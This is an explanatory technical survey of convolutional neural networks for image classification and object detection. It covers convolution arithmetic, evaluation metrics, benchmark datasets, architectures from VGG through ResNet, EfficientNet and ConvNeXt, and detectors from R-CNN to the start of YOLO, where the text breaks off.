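# Convolutional networks for image classification, detection and segmentation: how they work, how they fail, and what that means for safe deployment

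## What convolutional networks compute and how they are scored

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that turns an image into a prediction by passing it through successive layers of small numerical filters. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers in those filters, adjusting them until the predictions on a large set of labelled images are mostly right. Engineers used such networks to read handwritten characters in the 1990s. Since 2012 the networks have spread through most of computer vision, including uses where a mistake can hurt someone, such as processing images from a car's cameras or reading X-rays.

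### Sliding a filter over a grid

A greyscale picture is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. Convolution slides a smaller grid, the filter (or kernel), across it. At each position the computer multiplies every number in the filter by the pixel value underneath and adds up the products, and the sum becomes one number of the output. Here is a 4×4 image with a bright strip on its right-hand side, a 3×3 filter, and the result:

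```
image           filter          output

2  2  2  9      -1  0  1         0  21
2  2  2  9      -1  0  1         0  14
2  2  2  9      -1  0  1
2  2  2  2
```

The filter fits into the image in four positions. In the top right position, each of its three rows gives (−1 × 2) + (0 × 2) + (1 × 9) = 7, for a sum of 21. One step down, the bottom row covers no bright pixel and gives (−1 × 2) + (0 × 2) + (1 × 2) = 0, so the sum drops to 14. In the two left-hand positions, the filter covers only 2s and the sum is 0. The filter therefore produces large numbers at vertical edges where brightness rises from left to right, and its output (a "feature map") shows where those edges are.

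A colour photograph has three channels, one each for red, green and blue, so the filter has a grid of weights for each channel and the sums run over all three. A layer applies many filters, and their feature maps become the input channels of the next layer. Between layers the network usually sets negative values to zero, because without a non-linear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single convolution.

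The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step, and a larger stride gives a smaller output. Designers often add a border of zeros (padding) so that the map does not shrink. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the general rule for an input i pixels wide, a filter k wide, stride s and p zeros of padding on each side:

output width = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1

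where the brackets mean rounding down. For the example above that is (4 − 3)/1 + 1 = 2. Pooling slides a window in the same way but keeps only the largest value in it, or the average, which shrinks the map and makes the result less sensitive to small shifts of the picture.

The receptive field of a value inside the network is the region of the input image that can influence it. It is 3×3 pixels after one 3×3 layer, 5×5 after two and 7×7 after three. Strides and pooling make it grow much faster. So early layers can respond only to edges and blobs of colour, while later layers can respond to a wheel or a face.

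The last layer of a classifier gives one score per class. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. People read these numbers as probabilities, but they add up to 1 for any input, even an image with no cat, dog or horse in it.

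Training starts from random weights and uses gradient descent. The computer takes a batch of labelled images and computes a loss, which is higher when the softmax gives less probability to the correct labels. It then calculates how the loss would change with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next batch.

### Why the filters are shared

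The older alternative, a fully connected layer, has a separate weight for each pair of input and output. This design does not use the fact that nearby pixels in a photograph are more closely related than distant ones, or that an ear is the same pattern anywhere in the frame. A convolutional layer builds in both facts, since each output depends on a small patch and every patch gets the same weights. If the object moves, the response moves with it, which *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) calls translation equivariance.

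A convolutional layer can need far fewer weights than a fully connected one. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network now called AlexNet. Its first layer takes in 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three channels) and puts out 290,400, using 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 weights, or 34,848 weights in all. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs would need 150,528 × 290,400 weights, about 43.7 billion, more than a million times as many.

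AlexNet ends in three fully connected layers, the first of which contains most of the network's 60 million parameters. No convolutional layer contains more than 1% of the total, but when Krizhevsky and colleagues removed any one of the middle convolutional layers, top-1 accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points.

### Three tasks

The PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge (PASCAL VOC), a yearly competition that ended in 2012, established the division into tasks that the field still uses. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, defines each task by the question a system must answer.

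- Classification asks what the picture shows. In its usual form the output is one label for the whole image.
- Detection asks where the objects are. The output is a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence.
- Segmentation asks to which class each pixel belongs, so the output is a label for every pixel. Two pedestrians who overlap come out as one patch of "person", unless the task is instance segmentation, which wants a separate outline for each.

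One network can be used for classification, detection and segmentation. The layers that turn the image into feature maps are called the backbone, and a detector or segmenter adds more layers on top.

The tasks differ a good deal in how long their training images take to label. Everingham and colleagues estimate that outlining an object can easily take ten times as long as drawing a box around it. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) report spending more than an hour and a half per image on labelling and checking street scenes. Finely labelled segmentation datasets are small because the labelling takes so long.

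### Scores

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's most probable label is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its five most probable. In each case, the error rate is 100% minus the accuracy. Five guesses are allowed because a photograph can contain more than one thing. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, mention a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. They also tried a score that penalized confusing a dog with a container ship more than confusing two dog breeds, but dropped it because it ranked the competitors in the same order. That is reasonable for a competition, but someone deciding whether to install the network would want a score that separates serious mistakes from minor ones.

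In detection, intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted box fits the true one. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a predicted box of 20 × 20 pixels is centred on an object of 10 × 10, the IoU is 100/400, or 0.25. This box fails the usual threshold of 0.5, although its edges are only about 5 pixels off, which Russakovsky and colleagues give as the average error of human annotators. The same error around an object of 100 × 100 pixels gives an IoU of 10,000/12,100, or 0.83. Because a given error lowers IoU more for small objects, the ImageNet organisers lowered the threshold for them.

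Given this pass mark, precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that some box matches. A second box on the same object counts as a false alarm. Precision and recall both depend on how confident a box must be before it counts, so average precision combines precision across all confidence thresholds. Suppose the test images hold three cars and the detector returns four boxes, with confidences 0.9 (right), 0.8 (wrong), 0.7 (right) and 0.6 (wrong). It finds the first car at a precision of 1 and the second at a precision of 2/3, since two of the three boxes so far are right. It never finds the third, which counts as 0. The average of these three values is 0.56. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all classes.

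Benchmarks calculate average precision differently. COCO, the main detection benchmark, also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, as a copy of its scoring code on Hugging Face shows, so a COCO score is not comparable with one that uses 0.50 alone. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 2018 competition on cell images used the formula for IoU in place of precision but called the result "mean average precision", and that several influential papers then copied it.

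For segmentation the same overlap works on pixels. For each class, with TP the pixels correctly given that class, FP those wrongly given it and FN those missed,

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

and mean IoU (mIoU) averages this over classes. Medical researchers more often report the Dice score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which *Metrics reloaded* (2022) lists as another name for the F1 score. It contains the same information on a kinder scale: an IoU of 0.25 is a Dice score of 0.4.

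Large objects dominate any score based on counting pixels. When Cordts and colleagues halved the resolution of the true labels and scored them against the originals, the ordinary IoU hardly changed, but a version that gives small and large objects equal weight clearly fell. In medicine, small objects can matter more than the average score suggests. Reinke and colleagues show an example in which an algorithm finds nearly all the diseased volume in a scan but misses some small lesions entirely.

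### The standard datasets, and 2012

Four collections of labelled images recur throughout the literature.

- ImageNet holds about 14 million images in some 22,000 categories. The yearly ImageNet challenge used 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images, and "ImageNet accuracy" nearly always refers to that subset.
- PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, among them bus, sheep and sofa, with boxes and some pixel labels.
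- COCO consists of everyday scenes with an outline around each object. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, describe 328,000 images and 2.5 million objects of 91 types, and they searched for pairs such as "dog + car" to avoid neat portraits of single things. The version in use is smaller, with 80 categories and 1.5 million objects according to *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).
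- Cityscapes has 5,000 finely labelled street images, plus 20,000 coarse ones, from 50 cities in and around Germany, with 19 scored classes.

AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge in 2012. Averaging five networks trained only on the competition's data gave a top-5 error of 16.4%, and adding two networks that had also trained on extra images lowered it to 15.3%. The runner-up used hand-designed image features and had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. By 2013 most entrants had switched to deep convolutional networks. Later designs build on that result, from VGG and ResNet to the vision transformer (the main rival, which does not rely on convolution). *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts the winning error at 2.25% by 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human. The organisers then retired the classification contest.

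The comparison with humans holds for in-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on test images from the same source as the training images. The ImageNet organisers gathered new test photographs for the contest, but they took them from Flickr and other search engines, much as they had for the training set.

### Shifts and attacks

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a network trained on and those it meets in use. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two forms. In one, the new images come from places absent from the training data, such as another hospital or another wildlife camera. In the other, the same groups appear in different proportions, so poor accuracy on a group that was too small to affect the average much can begin to lower it. In one of the paper's examples, a network that classifies land use from satellite images is 55.3% accurate in the Americas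 and 32.8% accurate in Africa.

A distribution shift does not always reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues chose their ten datasets because accuracy dropped on them, but they also list datasets where it did not, including one for object recognition from cars in different locations. The effect of a shift therefore has to be measured, and benchmarks can easily omit the relevant conditions. The Cityscapes team deliberately did not record in heavy rain or snow, so a high mIoU on Cityscapes does not show how well a model works in those conditions.

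An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a particular network make a mistake. Given an image x, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes the network get x + δ wrong without moving any pixel value by more than a budget ε. A common budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to notice. The attacker often uses the gradient of the loss, as in training, but changes the pixels to increase the loss instead of changing the weights to reduce it. Image changes that are not computed from the network, such as noise, blur and fog, are called corruptions.

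### Wrong outputs and failed systems

All the scores above count network errors, meaning wrong outputs for given images. A system failure, such as a car hitting a pedestrian or a patient going home untreated, can happen without a network error, and a network error doesn't always lead to one.

A car's detector may miss a pedestrian in one video frame without causing harm, because it detected her in the frames before and after, or because a radar detected her. How much the extra frames help depends on whether the misses are independent. If a detector misses one time in a hundred, three independent misses in a row would happen one time in a million. But successive frames are almost identical, so whatever caused the first miss will probably cause the next. The system can also fail when the network is right, if the brakes act too late or a tired radiologist dismisses a correct warning.

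Researchers have studied these failures in seven ways. Most test the network alone, but some physical attacks, some clinical studies and the investigations also cover the machinery and people around it.

| Kind of study | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Altered images | How far does accuracy fall when noise, blur or fog of known strength degrades the test pictures? |
| Newly collected test sets | Does a benchmark score hold up on fresh photographs? |
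| Attacks in software | How small a change makes the network err, if the attacker controls the pixels? |
| Physical attacks | Do such changes still work as stickers or objects in front of a real camera? |
| Mathematical analysis | Why do perturbations exist, and can anyone prove that none within a given budget changes the answer? |
| Clinical studies | Does the network work in hospitals that supplied no training data, and do patients benefit? |
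| Investigations of systems in use | When a deployed system hurt someone, which part of it failed? |

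## Image classifiers from VGG to EfficientNet

AlexNet had eight layers with weights. Three years later, the winner of the ImageNet challenge had 152, and by 2019 a network with about an eighth of AlexNet's weights could score higher than the 152-layer design. Some of this progress came from better designs and some from better training methods, and the published scores combine the effects of both.

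### VGG and small filters

Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, tested how much depth alone improves accuracy. Their networks, known as VGG after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, use 3×3 filters almost everywhere, with a stride of 1 and enough padding to keep the feature maps the same size. Five pooling layers shrink the maps from 224 pixels across to 7, while the number of channels grows from 64 to 512. Three fully connected layers produce the class scores.

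AlexNet's first filters were 11×11, but a stack of small filters can cover the same region as a large one. Three 3×3 layers have a receptive field of 7×7 pixels, just like a single 7×7 layer, and they need fewer weights. If every layer has C channels going in and C coming out, it needs one small grid of weights for each of the C² pairs of channels:

three 3×3 layers: 3 × (3 × 3) × C² = 27C² weights

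one 7×7 layer: (7 × 7) × C² = 49C² weights

With 256 channels, a stack of three 3×3 layers has 1.8 million weights, compared with 3.2 million for a single 7×7 layer. The stack also applies the non-linear step three times instead of once, so it can compute more complicated functions of the same patch. It cannot reproduce every possible 7×7 filter, but Simonyan and Zisserman considered this restriction a useful form of regularisation (a limit that makes it harder for a network to memorise its training images).

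They trained versions of increasing depth on ImageNet, keeping the rest of the design fixed.

| Layers with weights | Top-1 error |
|---|---|
| 11 | 29.6% |
| 13 | 28.7% |
| 16 | 27.0% |
| 19 | 27.3% |

Adding layers reduced the error up to 16 layers, but not beyond. The 16-layer network had an error of 27.0%, compared with 28.1% for a version in which three of the layers had 1×1 filters, so the extra layers worked better when they also widened the receptive field. When Simonyan and Zisserman varied the size of the training images, the better network's error fell to 25.6%, nearly as large an improvement as the step from 13 layers to 16.

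The 16-layer VGG network has about 138 million weights. Roughly 103 million of them are in the first fully connected layer, which links 7 × 7 × 512 values to 4,096 outputs. Training one network took two to three weeks on four graphics processors (GPUs). VGG came second in the 2014 classification contest, with a top-5 error of 7.3% against 6.7% for the winner, GoogLeNet.

### Batch normalisation

Deep networks were also hard to start. Simonyan and Zisserman first trained the 11-layer version and copied some of its layers into the deeper ones, because a bad set of random starting weights could stall the training. (They later found that a better way of choosing random weights made this unnecessary.)

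A more general remedy came from Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*. Whenever training changes the early layers, the numbers that reach the later layers change too. Batch normalisation keeps those numbers in a standard range. For each channel it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the current batch of images, and replaces each value x with

γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

The network learns the scale γ and shift β along with its other weights, so it can still rescale each channel as needed. With batch normalization, the best ImageNet classifier of the time reached its previous accuracy in 7% of the training steps.

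Ioffe and Szegedy attributed batch normalization's success to steadier inputs. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) found that this steadiness had little to do with its success. They argue that the method makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change, which makes the gradient a more reliable guide to the next step. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) points out that batch normalization can't be used to train on one image at a time, because it needs batch statistics.

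### ResNet and the degradation problem

Batch normalisation made it possible to train networks of several dozen layers, but adding layers did not always improve accuracy. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared "plain" networks of different depths on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. The error rose with depth from 20 layers to 56, and was above 60% at 110 layers. The error on the training images rose too, which rules out overfitting, where a network does well on its training images but badly on new ones.

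The result is odd, because a deeper network can always match a shallower one if it uses the same layers and each added layer passes its input through unchanged. Gradient descent was failing to find a solution at least this good.

He and colleagues made the pass-through solution easy to reach. They grouped the layers into blocks of two or three and added a shortcut that carries the block's input x around the layers, so that the output is

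y = F(x) + x

where F is whatever the layers compute. The layers now have to learn only the difference between the output and the input (the residual, hence "ResNet"). To pass x through unchanged, they need only push their weights towards zero. On ImageNet this reversed the effect of depth, although the shortcuts added no weights:

| Top-1 error | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.94% | 28.54% |
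| With shortcuts | 27.88% | 25.03% |

In a second paper, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, worked out what the shortcuts do to the gradient. Call the input to the first block x₀ and the output of the n-th block xₙ. Each block adds its F to what it receives, so

xₙ = x₀ + F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ

To adjust the early layers, training needs to know how the loss changes with x₀. By the chain rule,

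∂loss/∂x₀ = ∂loss/∂xₙ × (1 + ∂(F₁ + … + Fₙ)/∂x₀)

The 1 is there because x₀ appears in the sum unchanged. It lets the gradient at the end of the network reach the beginning in full, however small the weights in between. The other term could cancel the 1 only by equalling −1, which is unlikely for every image in a batch. In a plain network, the gradient is a product with one factor per layer. If each factor were 0.9, only about 0.5% of the gradient would be left after 50 layers.

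The formula is exact only if nothing happens to the signal after the addition. The 2015 network set negative values to zero at that point, and at three places in the ImageNet version the shortcut also had to change the size of the maps. Experiments still support the idea. A 110-layer network had an error of 6.61% on CIFAR-10. Halving both the shortcut and F in every block raised the error to 12.35%. Putting a trainable 1×1 convolution on each shortcut raised it to 12.22%, even though such a layer could have learned to pass its input through unchanged. When He and colleagues moved the non-linear step off the main path, a network of 1,001 layers trained well and reached an error of 4.62%.

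"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" (2015) argues against vanishing gradients as the reason plain networks fail. With batch normalisation, the gradients in the plain networks had a healthy size, and training for three times as many steps did not fix the problem. The derivation explains why the gradient survives in a ResNet, but not why the plain 34-layer network trained worse than the 18-layer one. The paper's explanation for that, slow convergence, remained a conjecture.

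For the deepest versions, He and colleagues used a "bottleneck" block that needs less computation. A 1×1 convolution reduces 256 channels to 64, a 3×3 convolution works on those 64, and another 1×1 convolution restores the 256. The block has about 70,000 weights, compared with 1.18 million for two 3×3 layers on all 256 channels.

The 152-layer ResNet is built from such blocks and needs 11.3 billion multiply-adds per image (one multiplication and one addition each), fewer than the 15.3 billion of the 16-layer VGG. The ResNet's top-5 error was 4.49%, and a combination of six ResNets won the 2015 challenge with 3.57%. The improvement carried over to other tasks. Replacing an object detector's VGG backbone with a 101-layer ResNet raised its mAP on COCO from 21.2% to 27.2%.

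### EfficientNet and compound scaling

By 2019, designers could make a network more accurate by adding layers (depth), adding channels (width) or feeding in larger images (resolution). Most increased only one of the three. In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) looked for the best way to increase all three together.

EfficientNet starts from a small network, EfficientNet-B0, which an automated search found by balancing accuracy against computation. Its main component is the inverted bottleneck, a block that Sandler, Howard and colleagues (2018) designed for phones in *MobileNetV2*. A ResNet bottleneck reduces the number of channels, filters them, and then increases the number again. The inverted bottleneck first increases the number of channels, usually sixfold in EfficientNet, then filters them and reduces the number again. Its shortcut connects the two ends of the block, where there are fewer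 channels.

The middle layer can filter so many channels with relatively few weights because it is a depthwise convolution, which applies a single filter to each channel and does not mix channels. In a block that expands 40 channels to 240 and applies 5×5 filters, the depthwise layer needs 25 × 240 = 6,000 weights, while an ordinary convolution would need 25 × 240 × 240 = 1.44 million. The 1×1 layers on either side mix the channels.

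Compound scaling uses one number, φ, to set the size of the whole network:

depth × α^φ, width × β^φ, resolution × γ^φ, with α · β² · γ² ≈ 2

Width and resolution are squared in the constraint because doubling either one quadruples the computation, while doubling the depth only doubles it. Doubling the width gives each layer twice as many input channels and twice as many output channels, and doubling the side of an image gives it four times as many pixels. Under this constraint, each increase of φ by 1 roughly doubles the computation.

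A search on the small network gave α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15. For φ = 1, a stage with four layers and 80 channels grows to 4.8 layers (in practice 5) and 88 channels, and the input grows from 224 pixels to about 258. The computation increases by a factor of 1.2 × 1.21 × 1.3225 = 1.92, from 0.39 billion multiply-adds to about 0.75 billion. The nearest released model, EfficientNet-B2, takes 260-pixel images and needs 1.0 billion multiply-adds, so the formula gives only a rough estimate of the computation required.

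Scaling depth, width and resolution together improved accuracy more than scaling only one of them. With 1.8 to 1.9 billion multiply-adds, versions of B0 scaled in one dimension reached 78.9% to 79.1% top-1 accuracy, while the version scaled in all three reached 81.1%. The advantage was smaller on ResNet-50, where scaling all three gave 78.8% and scaling depth alone gave 78.1%.

| Network | Weights | Multiply-adds | Top-1 accuracy |
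|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 16 layers | 138 million | 15.3 billion | 71.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 4.1 billion | 76.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 million | 0.39 billion | 77.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 million | 11 billion | 77.8% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 7.8 million | 0.70 billion | 79.1% |
| GPipe | 557 million | not given | 84.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 66 million | 37 billion | 84.3% |

The VGG accuracy comes from a test by He and colleagues that averaged predictions over ten crops of each image, which tends to raise accuracy slightly. The other accuracies are from Tan and Le.

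### How much of the gain was training

Tan and Le credited their results to better training settings as well as to design and scaling. Comparison tables usually list older networks with the scores from their original papers, so they compare a new network trained with modern methods to networks trained with older ones.

In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) measured how much the training method matters by retraining ResNet-50 without changing its design. Their longest recipe goes through the training images 600 times instead of 90. It also blends pairs of images or pastes a piece of one into another, and uses a different loss and a different variant of gradient descent. Accuracy rose from 76.1% to 80.4%, with no extra data and the same 224-pixel test images.

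EfficientNet-B0, trained with the same recipe, stayed at 77.0%, more than three points below ResNet-50, which it had previously beaten by about one point. EfficientNet-B2 matched ResNet-50's 80.4%. Counts of arithmetic operations can be a poor guide to speed, since ResNet-50 needs four times as many multiply-adds as B2 but processed 2,537 images per second on a GPU, compared with 1,787 for B2.

This does not prove that ResNet-50 is the better design, since Wightman and colleagues tuned the recipe for it. EfficientNet-B4 did worse with their recipe than with its own (81.6% against 82.9%). Design still makes a difference when the training is the same. In one such comparison, reported in *EfficientNetV2* (2021), the new design needed 37% fewer multiply-adds than the older EfficientNet-B7 and trained about four times as fast.

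### Convolution against transformers

The vision transformer, the main alternative to convolution, came from language processing. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts an image into square patches, typically 16×16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers that encodes its content and position. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every patch with a weighted average of all the patches, using weights computed from their contents. Distant parts of the image can therefore influence each other from the first layer.

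A vision transformer has to learn from examples to treat a cat in the left corner of an image like a cat in the right corner, because nothing in its design makes it do so. Convolutional networks therefore tend to perform better when data are scarce, while transformers tend to perform better after pre-training (a first round of training on a large general dataset, before fine-tuning on the task itself). *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) summarises earlier research this way.

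However, many of those comparisons used ResNets trained with outdated methods. Wightman and colleagues found that the training recipe could change the ranking of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size. With the recipe tuned for ResNet-50, the ResNet had an accuracy of 79.9%, against 79.6% for DeiT-S. With the recipe tuned for DeiT-S, the transformer reached 80.4%, against 79.2% for ResNet-50.

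In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) compared convolutional networks with transformers by changing a ResNet-50 step by step to resemble Swin-T, without adding attention. Swin-T is a transformer that restricts attention to small windows and scores 81.3%. They called the modified ResNet ConvNeXt.

| Step | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its original training | 76.1% |
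| Training recipe similar to Swin's | 78.8% |
| More of the blocks in the third stage | 79.4% |
| First layer cuts the image into 4×4 patches | 79.5% |
| Depthwise convolutions, and 96 channels instead of 64 | 80.5% |
| Inverted bottlenecks | 80.6% |
| Depthwise layer moved to the start of each block | 79.9% |
| 7×7 filters instead of 3×3 | 80.6% |
| One non-linear step per block | 81.3% |
| Fewer normalisation layers | 81.4% |
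| A normalisation that does not depend on the batch | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for shrinking the maps | 82.0% |

Training accounts for 2.7 of the 5.9 points. ConvNeXt also brings back the 7×7 filter that VGG had made obsolete, because a depthwise 7×7 layer with C channels needs 49C weights instead of the 49C² in a standard layer. With pre-training on the larger ImageNet collection, the biggest ConvNeXt reached 87.8% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for the largest Swin in the comparison.

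Transformers might still have done better with far more data. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested this at Google DeepMind in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, using NFNets, a family of purely convolutional networks from 2021. They pre-trained the networks on JFT-4B, a collection of about 4 billion labelled images, and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The best network reached 90.4% accuracy after about 110,000 core-hours of pre-training on Google's TPU chips. Published vision transformers had reached 90.2% to 90.45% with an estimated 120,000 to 280,000 core-hours on the same chips. Smith and colleagues concluded that data and computation matter most for any sensibly designed network, and saw no strong evidence that transformers do better in a fair comparison. Their own comparison was imperfect, because the transformers had trained on a slightly smaller version of the dataset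 and the NFNets were optimised for TPUs and ran less well on other chips.

Transformers have nonetheless become the usual choice for large general-purpose vision models. AI Engineer's *How Transformers Finally Ate Vision* (2026), based on a talk by Isaac Robinson of Roboflow, a computer-vision company, attributes this to massive pre-training and to fast attention software that vision researchers could borrow from language models. Neither is an advantage of attention itself, and large images still require a lot of computation. Doubling the side of an image multiplies the computation for convolution by 4 and for full attention by 16. Some pre-trained families include both transformers and convolutional networks. DINOv3, a recent set of general-purpose backbones, has ConvNeXt versions.

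Researchers still regularly use convolutional classifiers in medical imaging, among other fields. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) includes an EfficientNetV2 and a ConvNeXt V2 alongside two transformers. *Is a CNN-Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model Is Available?* (2026) compares DenseNet121, an older convolutional network, with EVA-X-S, a model pre-trained for chest X-rays. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random image with the disease above a random one without it. With a shared recipe, DenseNet121 scored 0.808 and EVA-X-S scored 0.798. With EVA-X's own recipe, DenseNet121 scored 0.805 and EVA-X-S scored about 0.828. The models differ in both architecture and pre-training, so the result does not show which gave EVA-X-S its lead.

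### What an ablation can show

An ablation, like the ConvNeXt experiment, changes one part of a network at a time and measures the effect. It can show that a change raised accuracy on a particular test set, given the rest of the network at that point, so the order of the changes matters. Moving ConvNeXt's depthwise layer lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, and larger filters then raised it by the same amount. Neither number is very informative by itself.

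Small gains may also be due to chance. Wightman and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 with 100 different sets of random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the images, and got accuracies from 79.50% to 79.98%. Liu and colleagues averaged each of their steps over three runs, which reduces this variation, but a gain of 0.1 points could still be noise.

An ablation on ImageNet also doesn't show how much a change will help on other images. ResNet's shortcuts helped a great deal in detection. But the new training recipe, which gained 4.3 points on ImageNet, gained at most 0.7 points when Wightman and colleagues fine-tuned the network on five other datasets of animals, flowers, cars and everyday objects. Those datasets were also ordinary benchmarks, whose test images closely resemble their training images. A hospital choosing between two classifiers would learn little from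 a one-point gap on ImageNet. It would learn more by tuning the training of each and comparing them on its own scans.

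## Object detectors from R-CNN to YOLO

A detector has to find an unknown number of objects of any size, anywhere in the image. The first successful convolutional detectors cut out parts of the image and classified each one separately. Later designs locate and classify all the objects in a single pass through one network, which makes them fast enough for live video.

### R-CNN

*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) introduced R-CNN ("regions with CNN features"), which has five steps.

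1. Region proposals: an older algorithm, selective search, groups similar neighbouring pixels and produces about 2,000 boxes that might contain an object.
2. Cropping: the program cuts out each box with a small margin and stretches it to 227×227 pixels, whatever its shape.
3. Network pass: AlexNet turns each crop into 4,096 numbers. One image therefore needs about 2,000 passes.
4. Classification: a separate linear classifier for each class scores those numbers.
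5. Box refinement: a linear regression predicts how to shift and resize the box so that it fits the object better.

A last step deletes duplicate boxes. PASCAL VOC had too few labelled images to train the network from scratch, so Girshick and colleagues first trained it on ImageNet, then fine-tuned it on the crops, which added 8 points of mAP. R-CNN reached 53.7% mAP on PASCAL VOC 2010, compared with 35.1% for an earlier system that used the same region proposals with hand-designed features. Most of R-CNN's remaining false alarms were badly placed boxes, and the refinement step fixed enough of them to add 3 to 4 points.

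R-CNN could not find an object that selective search had missed. At an IoU of 0.5, its proposals covered about 98% of the objects in PASCAL VOC, but only 91.6% of those in ImageNet's detection images. R-CNN was also slow, taking 13 seconds per image on a GPU. Replacing AlexNet with the 16-layer VGG network raised mAP on the VOC 2007 test set from 58.5% to 66.0%, but increased the time per image to 47 seconds.

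### Fast R-CNN and Faster R-CNN

The 2,000 crops overlap heavily, so R-CNN processes the same pixels repeatedly. *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) runs the convolutional layers once on the whole image and crops the feature map instead. A step called RoI ("region of interest") pooling divides each proposal into a 7×7 grid and keeps the largest value in each cell. If a proposal covers 21×14 positions of the feature map, each cell covers 3×2 of them. The output is 7×7 for every proposal, so the same fully connected layers can process them all.

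Those layers have two outputs: class probabilities, including one for "background", and four numbers that refine the box. A single loss trains both:

loss = −log(probability of the true class) + box error

where the box error counts only for real objects. Training the two together gave an mAP of 66.9%, compared with 64.0% when Girshick trained the box refinement afterwards. The network now needed 0.32 seconds per image, but selective search took another 1.5 seconds or so.

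Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, replaced selective search with a region proposal network, a few extra layers that slide over the same feature map. At each position they start from nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. For each anchor they predict whether it contains an object, and four numbers that move and resize it. For an anchor with centre xₐ and width wₐ, the horizontal pair is

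tₓ = (x − xₐ) / wₐ and t_w = log(w / wₐ)

where x and w describe the corrected box. Suppose the anchor is 128 pixels wide and centred at 300. Predictions of 0.25 and 0.405 move the centre to 300 + 0.25 × 128 = 332 and widen the box to 128 × e^0.405 = 192 pixels.

An image of 1000×600 pixels has about 20,000 anchors. During training, an anchor counts as an object if its IoU with a true box exceeds 0.7, and as background if its IoU with every true box is below 0.3. Training ignores most of the anchors in between. In use, the network passes on only the best 300 proposals, which take 10 milliseconds to compute.

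| Detector (VGG backbone) | mAP, PASCAL VOC 2007 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| R-CNN | 66.0% | 47 s |
| Fast R-CNN | 66.9% | 1.8 s with proposals |
| Faster R-CNN | 69.9% | 0.2 s with proposals |

Fast R-CNN scored 68.1% with the code that Ren and colleagues released, so some of the last gain in accuracy may come from the implementation, though the gain in speed is clear.

Mask R-CNN (2017) extended Faster R-CNN to instance segmentation by adding a small convolutional branch that predicts which pixels in each box belong to the object. RoI pooling rounds box edges to whole positions on the feature map, which can shift an outline by several pixels. Mask R-CNN avoids this rounding by interpolating between positions.

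### YOLO

Even Faster R-CNN was too slow for live video. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, removed the proposal stage altogether. Their detector, YOLO, resizes the image to 448×448 pixels and divides it into a 7×7 grid, so each cell is 64 pixels wide. For each cell the network predicts two boxes, with five numbers per box (the centre's two coordinates, width, height and confidence), and a probability for each of the 20 PASCAL VOC classes. The output therefore has

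7 × 7 × (2 × 5 + 20) = 7 × 7 × 30 = 1,470 numbers

which describe 98 boxes. The confidence should equal the IoU between the predicted box and the true one, or zero if the cell has no object. Multiplying it by a class probability gives the final score.

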